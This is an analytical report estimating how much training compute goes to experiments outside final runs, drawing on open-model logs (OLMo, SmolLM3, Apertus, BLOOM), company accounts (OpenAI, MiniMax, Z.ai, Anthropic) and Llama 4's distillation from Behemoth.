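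The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has measured its development compute twice. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) covered the early OLMo models, from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. During each run, they logged the power draw of one server's chips several times a second and multiplied it by the number of servers.

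Development took 813 runs, 680,000 chip-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. The runs tested ways to keep training stable, starting values for the weights, mid-training recipes and mixtures of text. About 70% of the environmental impact came from experiments on models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so the hidden share of electricity was 33% and the multiplier was 1.5. Development used 680,000 of the 1.65 million total chip-hours, so by that measure the hidden share was 41% and the multiplier was 1.7.

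The energy figures slightly understate the hidden share because they count six internal experiments as final runs. The institute never released these six models, which together used 84 megawatt-hours. Counting them as development raises the hidden share to 40% and the multiplier to 1.7.

The hidden share of total compute rose from about a third in Morrison and colleagues' 2025 paper to 82% for Olmo 3. Their 2026 paper understates this increase because it gives the earlier share as about 50% of total compute. The 2025 paper had found that development used about 50% as much compute as final training, which is about a third of the total.

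They attribute it to a longer pipeline. A developer that only pre-trains has one main cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six stages, each with its own settings and data to test. Their stage-by-stage figures support only part of this explanation. (In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.)

| Olmo 3 stage | All H100 hours | Final runs | Hidden share | Multiplier |
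|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference tuning | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 91.8% | 12 |

The three post-training stages have very high hidden shares, but they are a small part of the total. Without them, development still accounts for 5.2 million of 6.6 million hours, or 79%. The earlier study also covered pre-training and mid-training experiments, so its 41% is most fairly compared with this 79%, which means most of the rise came from the stages before post-training.

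Data experiments account for much of the hidden compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the 100 billion tokens for mid-training. Researchers tested individual sources of text in quick experiments, then combined the promising ones into candidate mixtures, trained models on each mixture, and checked how well those models responded to post-training. Development for mid-training and data mixing took 2.4 million hours of compute, while the final runs took 62,000 hours.

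Ettinger and colleagues also give a cost for the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters. It took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This figure covers more than DeepSeek's $5.576 million did, because it includes evaluations and several attempts at some stages. For supervised fine-tuning, for example, the team trained four versions at once with different learning rates (the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights). The figure excludes the earlier research to develop the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. At the same price, all 8.34 million H100 hours behind the Olmo 3 family would cost $16.7 million.

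An operation count misses some of the chip-hours used even in the final run. The 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960 tokens per chip per second at normal speed, so 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. Pre-training actually took about 977,000, so a fifth of the time went to crashes, restarts and slow running. Wang and colleagues allow for such losses in their emissions estimates by multiplying each run's calculated time by a factor for restarts, debugging and warm-up, but this factor does not cover the experiments before the run.

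### Apertus and Marin: discarded work in larger projects

Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, training the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the operation count for DeepSeek-V3.

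The main Apertus run used around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime or the time spent loading weights. The Apertus team estimates that a realistic repeat of the run, with the software already working, would occupy 4,096 chips for 90 days. That comes to 8.8 million chip-hours, almost 50% more, and neither figure includes experiments.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller record. The team continued training the earlier models on text, images and audio, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the larger one. They logged about 2 million chip-hours for this continued pre-training, while the whole project was allocated 9 million, which gives a multiplier of about 4.5.

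That figure is rough because the team may not have used its whole allocation. The 2 million hours also omit post-training. Supervised fine-tuning of the larger model covered 155 billion tokens, about 8% as many as its continued pre-training, so including it would lower the multiplier only slightly. Including reinforcement learning could lower it further.

A bigger uncertainty is where the final run begins. The released weights of version 1.5 also depend on version 1.0's pre-training, so by a strict definition the final run includes those 6 million hours. Adding them to both the total and the final run lowers the multiplier to 1.9 (15 million divided by 8 million). The true figure would be higher, because the 15 million leaves out the experiments for version 1.0. A developer that builds on its own earlier model can therefore report very different multipliers from the same logs.

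Xu and colleagues discarded their first training run for the smaller model. They had doubled the learning rate because small ablations favoured it, but the benefit did not carry over to the real run. The launch scripts also missed the high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code, because team members had stored the training text in personal directories with no central list of its contents. The loss on text eventually recovered but the benchmark scores did not, and the team started again.

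They also trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model just to sort training questions. If it answered a question correctly at least once in eight tries, the question went into the training data without worked reasoning. For the rest, the team added a verified chain of reasoning. Neither released model inherits weights from this one, and its compute influenced them only through the choice of which examples should include reasoning.

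Marin, a project led from Stanford University, posts its experiments online as they happen, including the failures. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the team changed the architecture partway through to stop sudden jumps in the loss, and later repeated the last phase of pre-training after finding problems with the data. The log shows which work the team discarded. To get a multiplier, someone would have to decide which model each run belongs to and add up the compute.

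### BLOOM and OPT-175B

Two records from 2022 show that the hidden share was already large when most language models had little post-training. One is for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the open collaboration BigScience. In a 2022 paper on BLOOM's carbon footprint, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat calculated that the final run used 433 of the project's 1,163 megawatt-hours. That makes the hidden share 63% and the multiplier 2.7. The rest of the energy went to smaller models, experiments and evaluation. BigScience released some of the smaller models, so the 63% includes some compute that did produce published weights.

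Meta's OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, has a less detailed record. Its 2022 paper estimates that training emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and adds that ablations, baselines and downtime roughly double the total, which makes the multiplier about 2. Meta also published the team's logbook, which shows how often training broke down. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines.

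BLOOM's multiplier is higher than SmolLM3's or those of the early OLMo models, although its pipeline was simpler. One likely reason is that BigScience had less experience to draw on. It had to build its training software, vocabulary and text collection over about a year, whereas Hugging Face began SmolLM3 with a working recipe from SmolLM2 and had three months to adapt it. The experiments behind that recipe count toward an earlier project's total.

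### How large one research programme can be

Some of the most compute-intensive research isn't part of any model's development. In 2025 researchers at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, published a study known as Step Law on how to choose the learning rate and the batch size (the number of tokens processed between weight updates). They trained about 3,700 language models on a combined 100 trillion tokens, using nearly a million H800 hours. That is more than twice everything in SmolLM3's table and over a third of the time DeepSeek reported for V3. The main results are two formulas:

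learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Any developer can now put its own N and D into these formulas and skip much of the search.

The number of models trained is a poor guide to the compute involved. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose mixtures of training text, used more than 7,000 small models, the largest with 100 million parameters. Together they took about 6,600 chip-hours to train, an average of less than one each. Ten test models with 4 billion parameters took about 17,000. The reported experiments took about 34,000 chip-hours including evaluation. Preliminary work and failed jobs brought the whole project to an estimated 51,000, so about a third of the compute went to work that the results don't report.

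### The projects compared

| Project | Final run | Other compute | Unit | Multiplier | Missing from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 75 | About 75 | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | About 2 | Any breakdown of the other compute |
| BLOOM (2022) | 433 | 730 | Megawatt-hours | 2.7 | Work on machines outside the main French cluster |
| OLMo (2025), unreleased models moved to development | 829 | 543 | Megawatt-hours | 1.7 | Separate figures for post-training; data generation |
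| SmolLM3 (2025) | 276,480 | 161,280 | Chip-hours | 1.6 | Post-training; data generation; teachers; the SmolLM2 recipe |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 1.49 million | 6.85 million | H100 hours | 5.6 | Data generation, counted separately; outside teachers |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | About 2 million | About 7 million | Chip-hours, partly from an allocation | About 4.5 | Final post-training; version 1.0; outside teachers |

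An analyst can't safely apply a multiplier from one of these projects to another developer. The Allen Institute's own multiplier more than tripled between two generations of models. A regulator that applied the early OLMo multiplier to Olmo 3's final runs would have estimated a total of about 2.5 million H100 hours, but the institute used 8.3 million.

### Why the ratios are probably low

Open projects borrow heavily from earlier work. Hugging Face advises developers to start from a proven design, and notes that Moonshot AI started its Kimi K2 model from DeepSeek-V3's architecture. Developers can then skip experiments that others have already run. As a result, the hidden share counted from a project's own log can be small even when the knowledge behind the model took a great deal of compute to acquire.

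Data generated by other developers' models has the same effect. Xu and colleagues generated reasoning examples with Kimi-K2.6 and with models from Alibaba, Google and MiniMax. They ran these models on their own supercomputer, so the project's allocation may include generating the examples, but it doesn't include training the models that generated them. The same problem arises when a company uses its own unreleased model as the teacher, as Meta did for Llama 4 Maverick.

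Sometimes another company runs the experiments on the data. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, describes work on text that Arcee AI used to train its Trinity Large model. DatologyAI compared three ways of preparing the text for each of 13 language pairs, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens each time. It also did two larger test runs of a trillion tokens each. An inspector who saw every log at Arcee AI would miss these 41 runs. By the operation count, they come to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the 1.3 × 10²⁴ used to pre-train Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. That excludes the compute used by the models that filtered and rephrased the text.

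These records mostly leave out the compute used to make public datasets, which understates the compute behind each project. But adding a dataset's full compute to the total for every model that uses it would count the same compute many times.

The small size of most open models is weaker evidence that their ratios are low. Ablations for a large model can take relatively little compute. One of SmolLM3's larger ablations took about a hundredth of the main run's compute. Moonshot AI ran some ablations for Kimi K2 on a model with 0.5 billion active parameters, compared with K2's 32 billion. Training that model on 100 billion tokens would take about one ten-thousandth of K2's pre-training compute. But the failed first runs of SmolLM3 and Apertus 1.5 show why a developer planning a large final run might test closer to full scale.

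Some features of open projects raise the hidden share. Their researchers run experiments for publication, and part of the work on one model benefits the next. The early OLMo experiments, for instance, helped shape Olmo 3. Even so, Denain and Wu estimate from the finances of three commercial developers that the hidden share is 77–90% of their research and development compute spending. Olmo 3 falls within that range, while SmolLM3 and the early OLMo models fall well below it.

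## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: the hidden share read from company accounts

Commercial developers rarely publish logs of their experiments, but their total spending on compute sometimes becomes public. Journalists saw figures that OpenAI had given to investors in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending in the prospectuses they had to publish for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how much each company spent on final runs and how much on everything else.

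A company's compute bill covers inference, which means running finished models for customers, and research and development (R&D). R&D compute includes final runs as well as experiments, failed runs, data generation and models the company never releases. If the accounts give the R&D total and an analyst can estimate the final runs from outside, subtracting that estimate from the total gives an estimate of the hidden part.

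### From a compute bill to a hidden share

Denain and Wu start with the spending in the two prospectuses for the most recent year they could use, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and from July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai. They then list the models each company released in a window shifted three months later, since a company pays for training before it releases the model. For MiniMax, that window is calendar year 2025. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the base model's training only once.

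Epoch AI's database has estimates of training FLOP for most of these models. To convert FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu assume H800 chips, $1.50–3 per chip-hour, and 15–35% utilisation for everything except reinforcement learning. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. At 15% and $3 it costs $5.6 million, and at 35% and $1.50 it costs $1.2 million. The utilisation range looks reasonable, since the published figures for SmolLM3 and DeepSeek-V3 imply 20% and 33%. The cost of reinforcement learning is less certain. Denain and Wu use two utilisation ranges for it, and the same stage costs about three times as much at the middle of the lower range as at the middle of the higher one.

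The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total cost, and repeats this 50,000 times. Utilisation and price follow log-normal distributions, in which a value at least twice the median is as likely as one at most half the median. The estimate is the median result, and the ranges above run from the 10th to the 90th percentile to show its uncertainty.

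In each round, the simulation applies the same utilisation and price to all the models, because an analyst who misjudges the market price of chips misjudges it for every model. If the simulation drew these values separately for each model, a price that was too high for one would often cancel a price that was too low for another, and the final range would be misleadingly narrow.

### GPT-4.5 from its cluster

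The OpenAI estimate is older and uses a slightly different method. OpenAI doesn't publish parameter or token counts for its main models, so Epoch AI estimated a range of FLOP for each model and converted it to dollars. The exception was GPT-4.5, a very large language model released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the hardware because it had better evidence about the machines used to train the model, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona.

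| Input | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives

40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.19 billion

These extremes are much less likely than a low or high value for any single input. Each input has a one-in-ten chance of being below its low value, so if the three are independent, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them are. If the inputs are log-normally distributed, their medians are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are about $205 million and $750 million.

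Epoch AI has also published a lower, illustrative figure of "around $200 million" for GPT-4.5's pre-training, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A footnote to the same passage gives the expected cost as slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. The footnote's figure is closer to the hardware estimate.

OpenAI's other models add little. GPT-4o, its main model in 2024, is estimated at 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $14–70 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The range for the video generator Sora Turbo is wider, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but even the top of it comes to only $140 million. Epoch AI assumed that training the reasoning models, such as o1, took 1–30% of the compute of the model they started from.

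The final runs together cost about $480 million, and GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four-fifths of that, so the OpenAI result depends mostly on the size of one cluster and how long it ran. It also depends on the shifted window. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but didn't release it until the following year. A count of models released in 2024 would have missed it, and the final runs it did include would have come to under 2% of R&D spending.

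### Three companies, three multipliers

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs | Multiplier in dollars | Multiplier in FLOP if research runs at half the utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 | 2.7 |
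| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 | 4.6 |

The first four columns of figures come from Denain and Wu's results, and the multipliers are calculated from them. Final runs accounted for less than a quarter of R&D spending at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of the others.

The last column is only an illustration, because nobody outside these companies knows how efficiently their experiments used the chips. Even at half the utilisation, most of each company's FLOP would be outside the final runs.

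### Weak points in the spending figures

The $5 billion estimate for OpenAI depends partly on an assumption. According to the press reports that Epoch AI relied on, the company spent $3 billion on compute to train models and recorded another $1 billion as research compute amortised over "multiple years". The $1 billion would therefore be one year's portion of a larger cost spread over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes that cost $2 billion and brings the total to $5 billion.

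Using four years instead of two would make the total $7 billion, the final runs' share 6.9% and the multiplier almost 15. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the total would be $4 billion and the multiplier about 8. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI combined the training and research figures because it isn't clear how OpenAI distinguishes them.

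OpenAI's chip count provides a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. Growth at a constant percentage rate gives an average of about 214,000, or 1.9 billion chip-hours over the year. R&D took $5 billion of a $6.8 billion compute bill, so its proportional share would be about 1.4 billion chip-hours. GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours are 13% of that, while its $390 million cost is 8% of R&D compute spending.

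The two percentages differ because the whole bill works out to about $3.60 per chip-hour, more than any price Epoch AI assumed for the final run. OpenAI may have paid more than the market rate, the bill may include storage and networking, or the capacity estimate may be too low. Measured in chip-hours, all the final runs would account for about 16% of R&D compute, and the multiplier would be about 6 instead of 10. The capacity figures are too uncertain to replace the original estimate, but they suggest that 10 could be too high.

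MiniMax rents all its computing power. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a newsletter's reading of the two companies' prospectuses, reports that it has no training clusters of its own, so its bills should cover nearly all the compute it uses. The uncertain figure in the calculation is the cost of training its video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu lacked good information about how MiniMax trained it and estimated $18 million, with a 90% range of $5–51 million. They consider this plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue, but a product's revenue is only a rough guide to its training cost.

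Leaving out all the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's final-run share from 22.6% to 12.2%, which gives a multiplier of about 8. Denain and Wu point out that this makes the share too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. If that research's share of the budget equaled Hailuo's share of revenue, removing it too would raise the final-run share to about 18% and lower the multiplier to 5.5.

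Epoch AI's own figures for MiniMax also conflict. Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown, which cites a page of the prospectus, gives $142 million for only the last three. If the second figure is right and the missing quarter cost no more than the others, the full year cost up to $189 million, and the multiplier could be as high as 5.9.

For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025. That leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the second half of 2024, so spending would have grown more than fivefold in six months. At that rate, moving the window by one quarter can change the result a great deal. The $216 million also covers only fees to outside computing suppliers. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, bought computing hardware in 2022 and 2023, according to ChinaTalk. The total omits any research on its own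 machines, which makes the multiplier of 8 somewhat too low.

### Why a company's share doesn't belong to any one model

Multiplying GPT-4.5's estimated $390 million by OpenAI's ratio of 10.4 probably overstates what the model cost to develop. The result, $4.1 billion, would be four-fifths of everything OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, a year in which the company also worked on GPT-4o, Sora and its first reasoning models.

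One experiment can serve many models. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on experiments with training methods, then uses what it learned to train a small model for $10 million and a large one for $30 million. The accounts show a total of $100 million and a company-wide multiplier of 2.5, but there are several defensible ways to assign the $60 million to the two models.

| Rule for the shared $60 million | Small model's multiplier | Large model's multiplier |
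|---|---|---|
| Split it equally | 4 | 2 |
| Split it in proportion to the final runs | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Charge all of it to each model | 7 | 3 |
| Charge a model only for what the developer would have saved without it | 1 | 1 |

Charging the full cost of the shared experiments to each model shows how much compute that model depended on, but the two totals add up to $160 million, $60 million more than the developer spent. The last rule charges the shared experiments to neither model, because the developer would have needed them for the other one anyway. Even an inspector with every log would still have to choose a rule.

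Timing causes a related problem, because a model's research and its final run can fall in different years. A company might spend $80 million on research for every $20 million final run, with the research coming a year earlier. Each model then has a multiplier of 5. If the company doubles its spending every year, then in the year of a $20 million final run it also spends $160 million on research for the next model. The accounts for that year show $180 million and a multiplier of 9, although no model has a multiplier above 5.

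OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai were all growing quickly, so their multipliers probably contain some of this effect. The three-month shift in the release window corrects for the delay between training and release, but not for research done long before the final run that uses it. For example, some of OpenAI's 2024 research on reasoning presumably benefited GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, well outside the window.

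### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work, so it should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its R&D budget on final runs. Denain and Wu tested this on the three companies and judged the result inconclusive. MiniMax fits the prediction, with a final-run share more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's share, at 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax may also have had direct help, since Anthropic alleges that it trained on Claude's outputs.

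Even the support from MiniMax depends on Hailuo, its video models. Without them, MiniMax's share has a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%, which includes the central estimates for both of the other companies. The three companies also differ in ways unrelated to who is ahead. For example, MiniMax earns much of its money from companion chatbots and video, and the OpenAI figures cover an earlier year. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both followed the commercial leaders but had hidden shares of 37% and 82%, so the open projects don't show a pattern either.

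There is good evidence that knowledge spreads. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But the essay gives reasons to doubt that this lets a follower skip experiments. One is that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final runs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

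The final-run share is a poor measure of how much followers save, though, because a follower that copies a recipe can both run fewer experiments and train a cheaper final model. If both costs fall by similar proportions, the share hardly changes. By these estimates, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion outside its final runs, 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax, and its final runs cost 15 to 18 times as much as theirs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example of a final model trained with less compute, comparing an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

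A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent outside the final run to reach the same level of ability. Company accounts don't divide research spending by model, so they don't allow that comparison. The three cases do rule out the strong claim that a follower's development compute is little more than its final runs. Even MiniMax, which has the highest estimated final-run share of the three, spent more than three dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs.

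### Signs that the hidden share is growing

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely took less final-run compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT generation to use less than its predecessor. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made extra post-training far more useful, so OpenAI could start from a smaller base model and still get better results at tasks such as coding.

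In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs about as well as one that used $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind of post-training. The second model's final training run costs about a ninth as much, but research costs don't fall to match, because a developer has to test the new methods, build training tasks and collect data. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

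If OpenAI's final runs for 2025 also cost $480 million in total, their share fell to 5.3% and the multiplier rose to nearly 19. Keeping the share at 9.6% would have required $860 million. There is no public estimate of what OpenAI spent on these runs. The $9 billion for 2025 R&D compute was a projection, but Epoch AI's later work on chip users implies a similar figure, a little over $8 billion. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget, and divides the 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference.

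The change may not last. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning at their current pace for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A larger final run would lower the hidden share again unless research compute grew just as fast.

#### Anthropic's filing

Denain and Wu hoped that further stock-market listings would supply more data. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares. It reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026)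 reports that most of that expense went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

More than half of $8.945 billion is at least $4.5 billion over six months. For comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's R&D compute for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections.

This split separates research from serving customers, but it doesn't separate final runs from the rest of research, which is necessary for calculating a hidden share. An analyst would have to estimate Anthropic's final runs from outside, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI, and would have no parameter or token count to start from. As a rough guide, Anthropic's final runs would have had to cost at least $450 million in half a year, more than the central estimate for GPT-4.5, to make up even 10% of the R&D figure.

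Later figures show why dollars are becoming a worse measure of compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of this paid for compute under short-term commitments, which the company says costs significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Part of the increase therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computation. The hidden share in dollars would also depend on which chips ran which work. If Anthropic did its final runs on cheaper long-term chips and its experiments on more expensive short-term ones, the experiments' share of spending would be larger than their share of compute.

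*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. At that rate, there is a large mismatch between the research a company pays for in a year and the models it releases that year, so a high hidden share in one year's accounts is weaker evidence about any particular model.

#### AI agents as researchers

AI systems now do some of the research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, so a thousand such researchers would use $600 million, more than the estimated cost of all the OpenAI final runs in the 2024 study. List prices include a profit margin, so the compute itself costs less. But the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users use, and use is rising fast.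 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, also at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

The compute that AI agents use for research is easy to misclassify. An agent that writes code for an experiment is running a finished model, just as it would for a paying customer. A company could record that compute as R&D or as inference, and the choice would change the hidden share. The agents also start their own experiments, which use more compute. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research considerably. In its amended filing, Rijo reports, the company warns that it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

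Better-chosen experiments could have the opposite effect. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

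If OpenAI had needed 2.3 times less compute in 2024 for everything outside its final runs, the final runs' share would have been about 20% instead of 9.6%, and the multiplier about 5. But not all of that compute went to experiments that a better designer could have improved, and the compute used by the model that designs them would have to be added to the total. A company also has little reason to keep the savings. If it learns more per dollar from each experiment, it may well run more of them, and R&D spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing, with no sign of cutbacks.

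### Why company shares are larger than those of open projects

The hidden share was 77–90% at the three companies, compared with 37% for SmolLM3, 33–41% for the early OLMo models and 63% for BLOOM. Part of the gap comes from what each total includes. SmolLM3's log covers about three months of work on one model, while a year of company accounts covers every project, including failed products, unreleased models and research for models still years away. Open projects also borrow recipes and data, whereas OpenAI had fewer published recipes to follow in 2024 and had to spend more on its own mistakes. This difference explains less of the gap for MiniMax and Z.ai.

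Missing information also biases the two methods in opposite directions. Hugging Face added up the runs it had recorded, so its total omits unlogged experiments and the hidden share comes out too low. Epoch AI subtracted the estimated cost of final runs from a bill, so idle chips, storage fees, high rental prices and final runs it didn't know about stay in the remainder and look like research, which makes the hidden share too high.

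Accounting can't be the whole explanation, however. The Allen Institute worked from its own records for Olmo 3, and its hidden share of 82% is higher than the 77% Denain and Wu found for MiniMax.

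## Llama 4 Maverick and its unreleased teacher: compute that sits in another model

Some of a developer's largest uses of compute are full-scale training runs for models that are then used to train others. For example, in April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which had served as a teacher. By operation count, training Behemoth took over twenty times as much compute as training Maverick, and Meta has not published Behemoth's weights.

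### How distillation works

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from which token came next at each position in a text. In distillation, the student model also learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to every token in the vocabulary. After "she poured the coffee into the", the text might continue with "mug", but a good teacher also gives high probabilities to "cup" and "flask" and almost no probability to "justice". The student therefore gets far more information from the same amount of text.

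A typical training loss combines the two signals:

loss = w × (−Σ q(t) log p(t)) + (1 − w) × (−log p(next token))

Here q(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, p(t) is the student's, and w sets how much the teacher counts. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the models, describes a version in which this weighting changed during training.

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's full output at every position, and usually a shared vocabulary, so it mainly suits a developer that owns both models. A developer can instead have the teacher write text and use it as ordinary training data for the student. Anyone who can send questions to the teacher can do this, including a competitor.

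The student's final run can be small because it trains on good answers the teacher has already produced. DeepSeek tested this with a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, training one copy on R1's answers and another with reinforcement learning alone. The distilled copy averaged 71.55 on DeepSeek's benchmarks, against 58.45 for the reinforcement-learning copy, according to *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025). One pass over R1's 4.3 billion tokens of examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model of that size, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute Alibaba used to pre-train it.

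The advantage isn't always so large. When Mistral ran a similar comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model, the distilled version scored 60.71, compared with 58.91 for the version trained only by reinforcement learning.

### Maverick, Scout and Behemoth

Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces, gives token counts and chip-hours for the two released models. The figures for Behemoth come from the announcement.

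| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | H100 hours disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.38 million |
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 million |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | None |

On these figures, Behemoth used 23 times as much compute as Maverick. The 30 trillion tokens are an assumption, because Meta gives "more than 30 trillion" as the size of the overall data mixture, not of Behemoth's run, and Behemoth was still training at the time. If Behemoth trained on only 22 trillion tokens, as Maverick did, it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times as much as Maverick. Neither estimate includes Behemoth's post-training, for which Meta rebuilt its reinforcement-learning software.

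The announcement also says that Behemoth's pre-training ran on 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 48 days, which is a plausible length for a large run. The run would use 37 million chip-hours, five times the 7.38 million on the model card for Maverick and Scout together.

Training the teacher is only part of the cost of using it. To supply probabilities for the student's text, the teacher has to process that text as well, at 2N operations per token. Running Behemoth once over Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take

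2 × 288 × 10⁹ × 22 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is 5.6 times as much as training Maverick itself.

Meta avoided most of this through codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher while the teacher is still in pre-training. Behemoth already had to make a prediction for every token it trained on, so Meta could use those predictions as targets for Maverick without a second pass. Codistillation may also have saved a lot of storage. Llama 4's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so keeping every probability for 22 trillion positions would take around 9 million terabytes at two bytes each. The drawback is that some of the targets come from a partly trained teacher.

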